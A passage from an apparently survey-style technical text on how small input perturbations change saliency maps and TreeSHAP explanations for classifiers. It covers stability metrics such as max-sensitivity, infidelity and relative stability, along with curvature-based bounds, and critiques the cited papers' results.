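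Many tabular models combine the outputs of decision trees, either by averaging them, as in a random forest, or by summing them, as in XGBoost. Each tree compares features with thresholds, so the model's output stays constant until some feature crosses one. A gradient estimated from a tiny step is therefore usually zero.

The earlier model that outputs 1 if either feature is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise, is a small decision tree. At (0.51, 0.49), a step of 0.001 in either feature leaves the output at 1, so both gradient estimates are zero and the attack can't use them to choose a direction. But if a tester randomly changes each feature by up to 0.02, about one try in 16 lowers the first feature to 0.5 or less and raises the second above 0.5. The output is still 1, but the Shapley values change from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

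When TreeSHAP uses a fixed background dataset, its scores depend only on whether each feature value is above or below the trees' thresholds, so they also change in jumps. This version doesn't sample at random, so a tester doesn't need repeated runs to separate a real change from noise.

Rajhans and Khawarey compared three searches that don't need the model's gradients. ZOO estimates a gradient from small steps. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the model's loss. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels to find the boundary between classes. On a phishing dataset, XGBoost's average accuracy across the budgets was 0.98 under ZOO, about the same as without an attack, but 0.36 under Square Attack. Giving ZOO up to ten times as many steps didn't make it more effective.

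All three searches are designed to cause wrong predictions, so none is a prediction-preserving attack without modification. A tester could adapt the random search by keeping changes that increase the difference in TreeSHAP scores and rejecting any that change the output by more than a set tolerance.

### TreeSHAP drift in cybersecurity models

Rajhans and Khawarey also measured how TreeSHAP scores changed under the ZOO attack on four datasets, one of phishing pages and three of network traffic. They say that perturbations too weak to fool XGBoost still substantially changed its explanations. But they averaged over all the test records, including those whose predicted labels changed, so the accuracies are the main evidence about which predictions held.

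| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy, ZOO | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.214 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.159 |
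| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.056 |

Accuracy hardly changed for XGBoost on the phishing data and HIKARI-2021, so most predicted labels probably stayed the same. XGBoost on NF-ToN-IoT is a borderline case. In the other five rows, accuracy fell by 6 to 34 percentage points, so changed predictions may account for much of the change in the explanations. Even in the first two cases, the model's confidence could have changed.

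The stability index doesn't measure how large the changes were. If $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ is the average change in the TreeSHAP scores at budget $\varepsilon$, the index is

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\, d\varepsilon$$

Dividing by the final change removes the scale, so a change that grows in a straight line has an index of 0.5 whether the final change is 0.001 or 10. A low index means only that most of the change happened at a small budget. With ten evenly spaced budgets and the usual trapezoid approximation, the lowest possible index for a change that never shrinks is 0.056, which is exactly XGBoost's result on HIKARI-2021. There, the smallest perturbation (0.033 standard deviations) apparently changed the explanations as much as the largest, but the index can't show whether that change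 was big enough to matter.

Rajhans and Khawarey also explain that ZOO's steps on XGBoost are effectively random because its gradient estimates are close to zero. The two rows where the labels did not change are therefore closer to a noise control than to an attack, and an attack aimed at the explanation might change it more.

A tester could get a clearer answer from the same data by removing records whose predicted labels changed and reporting the raw change in scores beside the change in output. TreeSHAP scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the background data. If XGBoost's log-odds fall from 4 to 2, the scores must fall by 2 in total, even though the predicted label is the same. If the output doesn't change, any change in the scores only moves credit between features.

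Other tabular results are mixed. For three models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) found that the overlap between the top five features fell steadily as perturbations grew from 0.005 to 0.020. *FMMO* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise left TreeSHAP rankings unchanged for random forests and XGBoost on COMPAS and one other dataset. That study compares average TreeSHAP values to detect drift across whole datasets, and averages can hide changes in individual records. If noise shifts attribution from income to age for one person and from age to income for another, both averages can stay the same.

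## Scoring stability around an input

An attack shows how much a saliency map changes for one perturbed input. To measure the map's stability at an input $x$, a tester needs a score that covers every input within a chosen radius $r$ of $x$.

### The largest change and the average change

Max-sensitivity is the distance between the map at $x$ and the most different map within the radius:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|I(y) - I(x)\|$$

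*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) puts no condition on the model's output, so the most different map may belong to an input that the model labels differently. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) counts only inputs that get the same output as $x$. It also defines average sensitivity, which replaces the maximum with the mean over a chosen distribution of nearby inputs. Its neighborhoods consist of real records from the dataset, so an isolated record can score a perfect 0 because it has no neighbors.

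Yeh and colleagues prefer this maximum to the local Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the map by the distance between the inputs. For the gradient of a ReLU network, that ratio can be infinite. On the maximum function, it grows without limit as the inputs $(1, 1-\eta)$ and $(1-\eta, 1)$ approach each other:

| η | Distance between inputs | Distance between gradient maps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
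| 0.01 | 0.014 | 1.41 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00014 | 1.41 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000014 | 1.41 | 1,000,000 |

A search for the largest ratio would never converge, because a closer pair of inputs always gives a larger ratio. Max-sensitivity can't exceed 1.41 here, and it is finite for any method with bounded scores.

Both scores depend on the radius $r$, which limits the change to each feature. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient map's max-sensitivity is 0 for any $r$ below 0.005 and 1.41 for any $r$ above that. Average sensitivity rises more gradually. If the nearby inputs are spread evenly, one in eight lies across the border at $r = 0.01$, which gives an average of 0.18. At $r = 0.1$, 45 percent do, which gives 0.64. A single max-sensitivity value can't show whether the map flips right beside $x$ or only at the edge of the neighborhood, so it helps to report the score at several radii.

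### Dividing by what changed in the model

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) objects to measuring stability only by how much an explanation changes relative to the change in the input. A network can give two similar inputs the same label while processing them differently, and an accurate explanation should then change. In the paper's toy network, some altered inputs kept their label although their hidden activations resembled those of the other class.

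They propose three relative stability scores of the same form:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{\left\| \dfrac{I(x) - I(x')}{I(x)} \right\|}{\max\big(\Delta(x, x'),\, \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The maximum runs over altered inputs $x'$ with the same label. The numerator contains each feature's relative change in score, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Only $\Delta$ differs between the scores:

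- Relative input stability uses the relative change in the input features.
- Relative representation stability uses the relative change in the network's hidden activations.
- Relative output stability uses the absolute change in the logits.

Despite the names, a higher score means a less stable explanation.

The three scores can conflict even for the maximum function, which can be written as a small network with two hidden values, $x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. The table gives the scores for the function's Shapley values, with absent features set to zero and $\epsilon_{\min} = 0.001$. It compares two steps from (1.00, 0.99), a small one across the border $x_1 = x_2$ and a larger one that only raises $x_1$.

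| | Step to (0.99, 1.00) | Step to (1.10, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change in Shapley values | 0.028 | 0.198 |
| Relative change in input | 0.014 | 0.100 |
| Relative change in hidden values | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Change in logit | 0 | 0.10 |
| Relative input stability | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Relative representation stability | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Relative output stability | 28 | 2.0 |

The two steps are equally bad by the input score. The step across the border is 14 times worse by the output score, because the explanation changed but the logit didn't. The representation score reverses that order and makes both steps look harmless, because $x_1 - x_2$ starts at only 0.01 and so changes by 200 percent in one step and 1,000 percent in the other.

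If an attack holds the logits exactly fixed, the output score's denominator is $\epsilon_{\min}$, and lowering that constant from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the score from 28 to 283. The numerator can also be undefined. The gradient map at (1.00, 0.99) is (1, 0), so calculating the second feature's relative change requires dividing by zero. An implementation has to add a constant or skip such features, and an image map may have thousands of scores close to zero.

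Agarwal and colleagues also claim that the input score is at most the representation score times a factor that depends on the input and the network's first layer. In their proof, the relative change is a ratio of two vector lengths, but their scores use a separate ratio for each value. The step across the border is a counterexample, because the claimed upper bound there is about 0.016 and the actual input score is 2.0.

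They tested six attribution methods and a random control on three tables of personal records, using 100 test records and 50 random alterations of each. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output scores, with an average advantage of 12.7 percent, a small margin for scores that react so strongly to values near zero. Their description of the alterations is also puzzling. Taken literally, it means they replaced every yes-no field with a random draw that is 1 only 3 percent of the time, which would turn nearly every 1 into a 0. They may have meant that 3 percent of the fields flip.

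*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still includes all three scores in its review of stability measures.

### What an estimate proves

Max-sensitivity is a maximum over infinitely many inputs, and a tester can try only some of them. Random sampling and attacks therefore give lower bounds. If the largest change found is 0.4, the true maximum is at least 0.4 and may be much larger. The largest change among sampled inputs captures worst-case instability only if a sample lands near the worst input, although *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes it as capturing worst-case instability.

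An attacker needs only one nearby input that causes a large change in the saliency map, and random sampling can easily miss it. For the maximum function at (1.00, 0.99) with $r = 0.006$, only 1 in 72 nearby inputs lies across the border. Fifty random samples, the number Yeh and colleagues used, miss all of them about half the time. If 50 samples show no large change, a tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that inputs causing large changes make up less than about 6 percent of the neighborhood.

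Sampling is even weaker for images, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. Suppose a map depends on the average brightness of an MNIST digit. An attacker who brightens all 784 pixels by $r$ raises the average by $r$, while a random change within the same limit typically moves it by about 2 percent of $r$. An attack that follows gradients can find much larger changes in the map than sampling, but it may still miss the largest.

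An upper bound, or certificate, has to come from a proof that covers every input in the neighborhood, like the limit that Lin and colleagues derived for Shapley values. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, derive a bound for gradient-based maps. Let $H$ be the matrix of derivatives of every pixel's score with respect to every pixel's brightness. If the map changes linearly within the neighborhood, then

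$$\|I(x+\delta) - I(x)\|_2 \le \xi_{\max}\, \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $H$, which is the largest factor by which $H$ can stretch a vector. For a per-pixel limit, the exact worst case is computationally intractable, so it is replaced by a looser formula, $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $HH^\top$.

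Requiring the label to stay the same doesn't lower the Euclidean bound. Under the linear assumption, the most damaging change is equally damaging with its sign reversed, and at most one of the two can push the input into the runner-up class.

Wang and Kong's calculation is not a strict certificate, because it relies on the linear assumption. Like the gradient-based attacks, it uses a softplus copy of the network. For the maximum function at (1.00, 0.99), a copy with $\beta = 100$ has $\xi_{\max} = 39.3$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the formula limits the map's change to 0.39. But a step of length 0.01 straight toward the border changes the copy's map by 0.47 and the original model's map by 1.41.

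Wang and Kong add a correction for inputs where the assumption fails. They measure the actual change for one step in the direction that $H$ stretches most, and if it exceeds the linear estimate, they use it as the bound instead. Neither the estimate nor the single measurement covers the whole neighborhood.

The bounds on integrated gradients were tested on six networks, each trained with a different robustness method, and each image was attacked 20 times. The table gives the average bound, before any correction, divided by the average change under attack, with each range covering all six networks.

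| Dataset | Bound ÷ attack, Euclidean limit | Attacked maps beyond the Euclidean bound | Bound ÷ attack, per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2 to 5.7 | 1.3% to 6.2% | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Fashion MNIST | 1.1 to 1.6 | 0% to 6.2% | 2.8 to 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1 to 10.6 | 0% to 0.4% | 1.9 to 2.4 |

Some attacked maps went beyond the Euclidean bound, so the linear assumption also fails on real networks. None went beyond the per-pixel bound. Where the ratio is 2, the true worst case could be close to what the attack found or twice as large.

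The ratios probably overstate the uncertainty. Wang and Kong averaged the results of the 20 attacks on each image instead of keeping the most damaging one. Their Euclidean attack was PGD, which tries to change the prediction, so an attack aimed at the map would probably have come closer to the bound. For a few images, the average was within 0.0001 of the bound.

### A perfectly stable map can be useless

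A method that returns the same map for every input has a max-sensitivity of 0, as Yeh and colleagues point out, but its map contains no information about the prediction. A less obvious way to lower the score is to average any map with one fixed picture, which halves its max-sensitivity and adds no information about the model.

Yeh and colleagues therefore pair max-sensitivity with infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the model's response to changes in the input:

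$$\text{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\big(u \cdot I(x) - (f(x) - f(x-u))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $u$ is a random change subtracted from the input. The map implies that the output will fall by $u \cdot I(x)$, and $f(x) - f(x-u)$ is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better. The formula suits maps such as the gradient, whose scores are rates per unit of input. Maps whose scores are contributions, such as integrated gradients, need a rescaled version. The tester must also choose the distribution of $u$, which might be small noise or the removal of square patches. A map can score well with one distribution and badly with another.

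For the maximum function, suppose $u$ raises or lowers each feature by 0.1, with all four combinations equally likely:

| Map | Infidelity at (1.00, 0.99) | Infidelity at (1.00, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0090 | 0 |
| Constant map (0.5, 0.5) | 0.0045 | 0.0050 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1, many copies | 0.0045 | 0.0000 |

The gradient predicts every change exactly at (1.00, 0.50), which is far from the border, but the constant map does not. Near the border, the gradient is wrong for the one combination that crosses it, and an even split of credit does better. SmoothGrad matches the better of the two at each input.

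Yeh and colleagues also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained one model to classify captioned pictures of birds and frogs from the picture alone, and another from the caption alone. Sixteen people looked at saliency maps and judged which part each model used. With gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps, they were right 47 to 53 percent of the time, close to chance. With a map built to minimize infidelity, they were right 88 percent of the time. That map had an advantage, because its $u$ removed exactly the two halves of the image that people had to choose between.

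A faithful map can also be unstable. On ImageNet, a map built to minimize infidelity under square-patch removal had an infidelity of 0.04, compared with 0.25 for gradient times input, but its max-sensitivity was 1.33, the highest of all the methods tested. Some of that sensitivity may be sampling noise, since the map was computed from 20,000 random samples.

### When smoothing improves both scores

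Smoothing replaces a saliency map with a weighted average of the maps at nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does with the gradient. Yeh and colleagues prove that the smoothed map's max-sensitivity is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original maps at those inputs. Smoothing must therefore reduce max-sensitivity at an unstable input surrounded by stable ones.

Their result for infidelity needs more conditions:

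$$\text{INFD}_{\text{smoothed}}(x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \big(\text{average } \text{INFD}_{\text{original}} \text{ nearby}\big)$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's response to $u$ varies little across the neighborhood compared with the size of the maps' errors. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if the errors at nearby inputs have opposite signs and cancel. With $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, the factor is 0.63, so smoothing lowers infidelity below its average over nearby inputs. With $C_1 = 0.09$ and the same $C_2$, the factor is 1.25, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement. The theorem's stated condition, $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.71), is too loose because the factor is positive only for $C_1$ below 0.25.

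In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues scaled each map to length 1 before computing max-sensitivity. They used a per-pixel radius of 0.1 for the test and 0.2 for the smoothing. Each cell gives the average before and after smoothing:

| Dataset and map | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient times input | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
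| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Smoothing cut max-sensitivity roughly in half on MNIST and ImageNet, but lowered infidelity by only 1 to 21 percent across the results in the table. For gradient times input on CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity was the same to two decimal places with and without smoothing, although Yeh and colleagues say that smoothing improved both scores in every case.

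Too much smoothing can increase a saliency map's infidelity. In an MNIST experiment, max-sensitivity kept falling as the smoothing radius widened from 0.1 to 2.0, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Similarly, for the maximum function at (1.00, 0.50), SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 2$ gives the map (0.57, 0.43), which is close to the constant map, and raises infidelity from 0 to 0.0037. Sarpong and Commey describe an underlying conflict between accuracy at $x$ and accuracy averaged over the neighborhood.

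### What to report with a stability score

Yeh and colleagues report two very different max-sensitivities for gradient times input on MNIST: 0.56 in their main results and 2.32 in an appendix, with no explanation. Two maps of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, so the 2.32 must come from maps on a different scale. To make a score usable, a tester should report:

- The radius, and whether it limits each pixel's change or the Euclidean distance.
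- The normalization of the maps, since max-sensitivity depends on the scale of the scores.
- The search method, including the number of steps for an attack, and whether the prediction had to stay the same.
- The number of samples. The largest of 1,000 changes is usually greater than the largest of 50, so sampled maxima are comparable only if the numbers match.
- The random seed, for the search and for any attribution method that samples. In the example with $r = 0.006$, the seed alone can decide whether a tester reports 0 or 1.41.

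## Why a small step can turn the gradient

A tester can measure how far a saliency map moves without knowing why it moves. For gradient maps, the explanation starts with the model's second derivatives. If the input changes by a small $\delta$, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}$$

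$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which pixel $i$'s score changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. In a linear model every entry is zero. Wang and colleagues show that, under this approximation, a step changes the gradient by at most the step's length times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$. Wang and Kong use the same kind of bound.

### How many small changes add up

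Ghorbani and colleagues argue that this effect grows with the number of pixels. They use the simplest model that isn't linear, a weighted sum followed by a curved function $g$:

$$S = g(w \cdot x), \qquad \nabla S = g'(w \cdot x)\, w, \qquad H = g''(w \cdot x)\, w w^\top$$

Dividing the change in feature $i$'s score by the score itself gives

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = (w \cdot \delta)\, \frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

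An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ maximizes $w \cdot \delta$ by moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives $w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ entries are equally large, the sum is $\sqrt{d}$. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $w \cdot \delta$ is then about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and 12.3 for a color image of 227 by 227 pixels (154,587 values). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically give only about 0.03 for either image.

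The growth depends on two assumptions. The weights have to be spread over many pixels, since changing the other pixels has no effect on a model that uses only one. The per-pixel limit also has to stay the same as images get larger. If preprocessing scaled every image to the same length, as Ghorbani and colleagues suggest, a change of 8 brightness levels would become smaller in larger images, and the growth would cancel out.

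A more serious problem with the argument is that the relative change is the same for every feature, because the right-hand side of the formula doesn't depend on $i$. Suppose the gradient is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and an attack halves $g'$. The new gradient is (0.30, 0.15, 0.05), and after dividing by the sum, the map is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) again. This holds for steps of any size, since the gradient is always a multiple of $w$. Ghorbani and colleagues normalize their maps, so this model's map never changes by their scores.

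If $g$ is increasing, an attack also can't change this model's gradient while preserving its prediction, because keeping the output fixed keeps $w \cdot x$ fixed, and therefore the gradient. The dimension argument explains why many invisible changes can add up to a large effect, but not how that effect can change the pixels' saliency ranking while the prediction stays the same.

### Why a new ranking needs at least two hidden units

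Ghorbani and colleagues' second model has a layer of hidden units, each with its own weight vector $w_j$ and output weight $v_j$:

$$S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x), \qquad \nabla S = \sum_j v_j\, g'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j$$

The map is now a mixture of the patterns $w_j$, and the first-order change in it is

$$H\delta = \sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j \cdot x)\,(w_j \cdot \delta)\, w_j$$

The ranking can change only if the mixture changes. This requires at least two units with different patterns and a step that changes their shares by different proportions.

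For perpendicular patterns, Ghorbani and colleagues work out which step of a given length changes the gradient most. It follows a single pattern, the one with the largest value of $|v_j\, g''(w_j \cdot x)|\, \|w_j\|^2$. The step that changes the output fastest follows the gradient, which mixes all the patterns. The two directions therefore differ whenever more than one unit contributes to the gradient. (Ghorbani and colleagues name $g' = g''$ as an exception, but the gradient would still be a mixture in that case.)

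The maximum of two features can be written as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which has the patterns (0, 1) and (1, −1). If softplus replaces the ReLU, only the second pattern has a nonzero second derivative, so the saliency map changes fastest when one feature rises and the other falls by the same amount. At (1, 1), the output rises fastest when both features rise equally. These two directions are perpendicular, so an attacker can shift saliency from one feature to the other while hardly changing the output.

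Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a softplus version of their network, and describe the directions as orthogonal. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 input values are usually within about 2 degrees of perpendicular, so a near-right angle isn't a special property of saliency maps.

An attacker can remove the part of a step that changes the output, so the step doesn't have to start at a right angle to the gradient. For small steps, keeping one logit fixed rules out only one of the 3,072 independent input directions, and keeping all ten class logits fixed rules out at most ten.

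### Moving along a surface of constant output

Dombrowski and colleagues consider only inputs that give the same output as the original input. In a model with two features, these inputs form a curve, like a contour line on a map. With $d$ features, they form a surface with $d-1$ dimensions.

The gradient is perpendicular, or normal, to this surface at every point, because a tiny step along the surface doesn't change the output. An attacker who stays on the surface can change the relative scores only by reaching a place where the normal points in a different direction. Dividing the gradient by its length leaves just this direction:

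$$n(x) = \frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

Principal curvatures measure how fast the normal $n$ turns along the surface. On a sphere of radius 2, the normal turns by 1/2 radian per unit of distance in every direction, so a step of 0.1 turns it by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. On a cylinder of radius 2, one principal curvature is 1/2 (around the cylinder) and the other is 0 (along its length). For a model with $d$ features, the surface has $d-1$ principal curvatures at each point. The largest in absolute value, $|\lambda_{\max}|$, is the fastest rate at which a step along the surface can turn the normal.

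The theorem also uses the geodesic distance $d_g(p,q)$, the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $q$ that stays on the surface. For two cities, this is the distance over the ground, not the length of a straight tunnel between them.

Consider a network with softplus units of sharpness $\beta$, and suppose that its gradient has length at least $c$ throughout a connected piece of the surface near $p$. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for any other input $q$ on that piece,

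$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p,q) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p,q)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature anywhere on the piece, and $C$ depends on the network's weights and on $c$. The proof has four steps:

1. **Limit the Hessian.** Differentiating the network twice gives a group of terms for each layer. Each term multiplies together weights, softplus slopes (at most 1) and one softplus second derivative (at most $\beta/4$). The size of the Hessian is therefore at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights.
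2. **Convert the Hessian into curvature.** Differentiating $n$ along the surface gives two parts. One is the Hessian divided by the gradient's length. The other points along the gradient, so it has no component within the surface and drops out.
3. **Limit the largest curvature.** The gradient's length is at least $c$, so $|\lambda_{\max}|$ is at most the limit from step 1 divided by $c$.
4. **Add up the turning along a path.** A short piece of path can turn $n$ by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times its length. The shortest path gives the lowest total.

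The condition on the gradient's length is necessary because a tiny change can reverse the direction of a gradient that is close to zero.

### The smoothed maximum

A smoothed version of the maximum shows the theorem at work:

$$f_\beta(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(e^{\beta x_1} + e^{\beta x_2}\right) = x_2 + \text{softplus}_\beta(x_1 - x_2)$$

$$\frac{\partial f_\beta}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial f_\beta}{\partial x_2} = 1 - \frac{\partial f_\beta}{\partial x_1}$$

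The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) give the same output by symmetry, so they lie on the same contour line. The straight-line distance between them is 0.0141. The last two columns compare the actual change in $n$ with the limit $|\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g$.

| β | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in n | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.0998 | 0.1000 |
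| 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0.00005, 0.99995) | 1.41 | 13.4 |

With $\beta = 1{,}000$ the gradient flips almost completely, while with $\beta = 10$ each entry changes by only 0.05. The contour bends most sharply where the two features are equal, with a curvature of about $0.71\beta$.

For $\beta = 10$, the contour bends at a nearly constant rate between the two inputs, so the limit is almost exact. For $\beta = 1{,}000$, the contour is two nearly straight lines that meet in a tight corner. The normal turns only near the corner, but the formula applies the corner's curvature to the whole path. The resulting limit of 13.4 is useless because two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart.

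The first-order formula fails in the opposite way. At $\beta = 10$, the Hessian at (1.00, 0.99) predicts that the gradient will change by 0.071, which is correct. At $\beta = 1{,}000$, it predicts a change of 0.0013, but the actual change is 1.41, because the model is almost perfectly flat at the starting point and bends sharply 0.007 away. A small Hessian at the original input is therefore no evidence that the map is stable within the attacker's budget.

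Lowering $\beta$ from 1,000 to 10 steadies the gradient but also changes the function slightly, raising its output at (1.00, 0.99) from 1.000 to 1.064.

A low $\beta$ doesn't guarantee a steady gradient, because larger weights can cancel its effect. In a follow-up, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, show how to convert a network to a different $\beta$ without changing any of its outputs. For a single unit, the conversion is

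$$\text{softplus}_{1000}(z) = \tfrac{1}{100}\,\text{softplus}_{10}(100\,z)$$

The weights and $\beta$ together determine the curvature, so a unit with $\beta = 10$ has the same sharp corner as one with $\beta = 1{,}000$ if its incoming weights are 100 times larger and its outgoing weights 100 times smaller.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem sets an upper limit on how much the map can change. A low limit would guarantee a stable map, but a high one doesn't show that an attack will succeed, because the attacker may not find the direction of the sharpest bend. Turning the normal at all is also easier than turning it toward a map chosen in advance, so the theorem doesn't support the separate claim that an attacker can produce arbitrary maps.

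The version with $\beta C$ is also extremely loose. In the follow-up, Dombrowski and colleagues report a Hessian norm of about 504 and a weight norm of 30 for a six-layer network trained with $\beta = 10$ and no weight decay. Even if each layer's norm were only 10, the general formula for fully connected networks would allow a Hessian norm of about 3 trillion. Ghorbani and colleagues, who derive a similar limit from the weights, concede that such limits are rarely tight in practice.

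The 2019 paper draws another lesson from the theorem, that two inputs can be very close together and still far apart along a curved surface, which would let their maps differ drastically. The follow-up shows that a long detour isn't enough. It drops the requirement of constant output and proves

$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\| \le H^*\, L$$

where $H^*$ is the largest size of the Hessian and $L$ is the length of any path between the two inputs. The path can be the straight line, whose length is just the size of the perturbation. However long the route along the surface, the gradients of two close inputs can differ greatly only if the Hessian is large somewhere between them.

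Both results cover only gradient maps. Dombrowski and colleagues leave propagation methods such as LRP to future work, although their attack also changed LRP maps. In their follow-up, they tested CIFAR-10 images by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the input range. On the same ordinary ReLU network, the average correlation between old and new maps was 0.32 for the gradient but 0.91 for LRP, so the curvature that turns a network's gradient evidently doesn't affect all of its maps equally.

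The theorem gives no limit for a ReLU network. As $\beta$ rises, softplus approaches ReLU and $\beta C$ grows without bound. The surface of constant output becomes flat pieces with zero curvature, joined at kinks where the curvature is infinite. The researchers attacked ReLU networks, so the theorem covers only the smooth copies they used during the search.

Dombrowski and colleagues partly fill this gap in the follow-up. They treat the second derivative of a ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1, so that crossing a kink adds a finite jump to the gradient. For a path of constant output that crosses $K$ kinks, they obtain

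$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+\delta)\|^2 \le K \prod_l \|W^{(l)}\|_F^2$$

where $\|W^{(l)}\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of layer $l$'s squared weights.

The paper's example is a network that sums the outputs of two ReLU units with the patterns $w_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Along the path, the first unit switches on and then the second switches off, so the gradient changes from $w_2$ to $w_1 + w_2$ to $w_1$. The total change is 1.41, and the formula's upper bound is 2.83.

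This formula probably adds little on larger networks. The gradient of a ReLU network is never longer than the product of its layers' norms, so two gradients can differ by at most twice that product. Once a path crosses four kinks, the formula's bound is at least that large, and a path through a real image network may cross far more.

### Why integrated gradients are only partly protected

To first order, an input change $\delta$ alters an integrated gradients map with the reference $x'$ by

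$$(x - x') \odot \int_0^1 t\, H\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,\delta\; dt \;+\; \delta \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\, dt$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The factor $t$ appears because points on the line from the reference to the input move less the closer they are to the reference. If the Hessian were the same all along the line, the first term would be half as large as the corresponding change in gradient times input.

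The protection depends on how the line meets the border between regions. With the reference (0, 0), the maximum of two features gets no protection, because the whole line moves to the other side of the border when the input does. Smoothing with $\beta = 1{,}000$ barely helps, since the map is still (0.93, 0.07) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.07, 0.93) at (0.99, 1.00).

With the reference (0, 0.5) instead, the maps for (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are nearly the same, at (0.02, 0.48) and (0, 0.50), even though the gradient at the input still flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The line to (1.00, 0.99) stays on the side where $x_2$ is larger for 98 percent of its length and crosses the border just before the end, while the line to (0.99, 1.00) never crosses it. Averaging therefore keeps the map nearly unchanged when the border cuts across the line near the input, but not when the border runs alongside the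 line.

Wang and colleagues describe a small ReLU network in which two nearby inputs lie on opposite sides of a ridge in the output. The lines from the reference to them can pass through regions with very different gradients. They give this as a reason why attacks on the gradient map can carry over to integrated gradients.

The follow-up's noise test also fits partial protection. The average correlation was 0.32 for the gradient, 0.44 for gradient times input and 0.53 for integrated gradients. Multiplying the gradient by the image, without any averaging along a line, therefore gives more than half of integrated gradients' improvement over the plain gradient. The noise also lowered the network's accuracy somewhat, so a few of the changes in the maps may reflect changed predictions.

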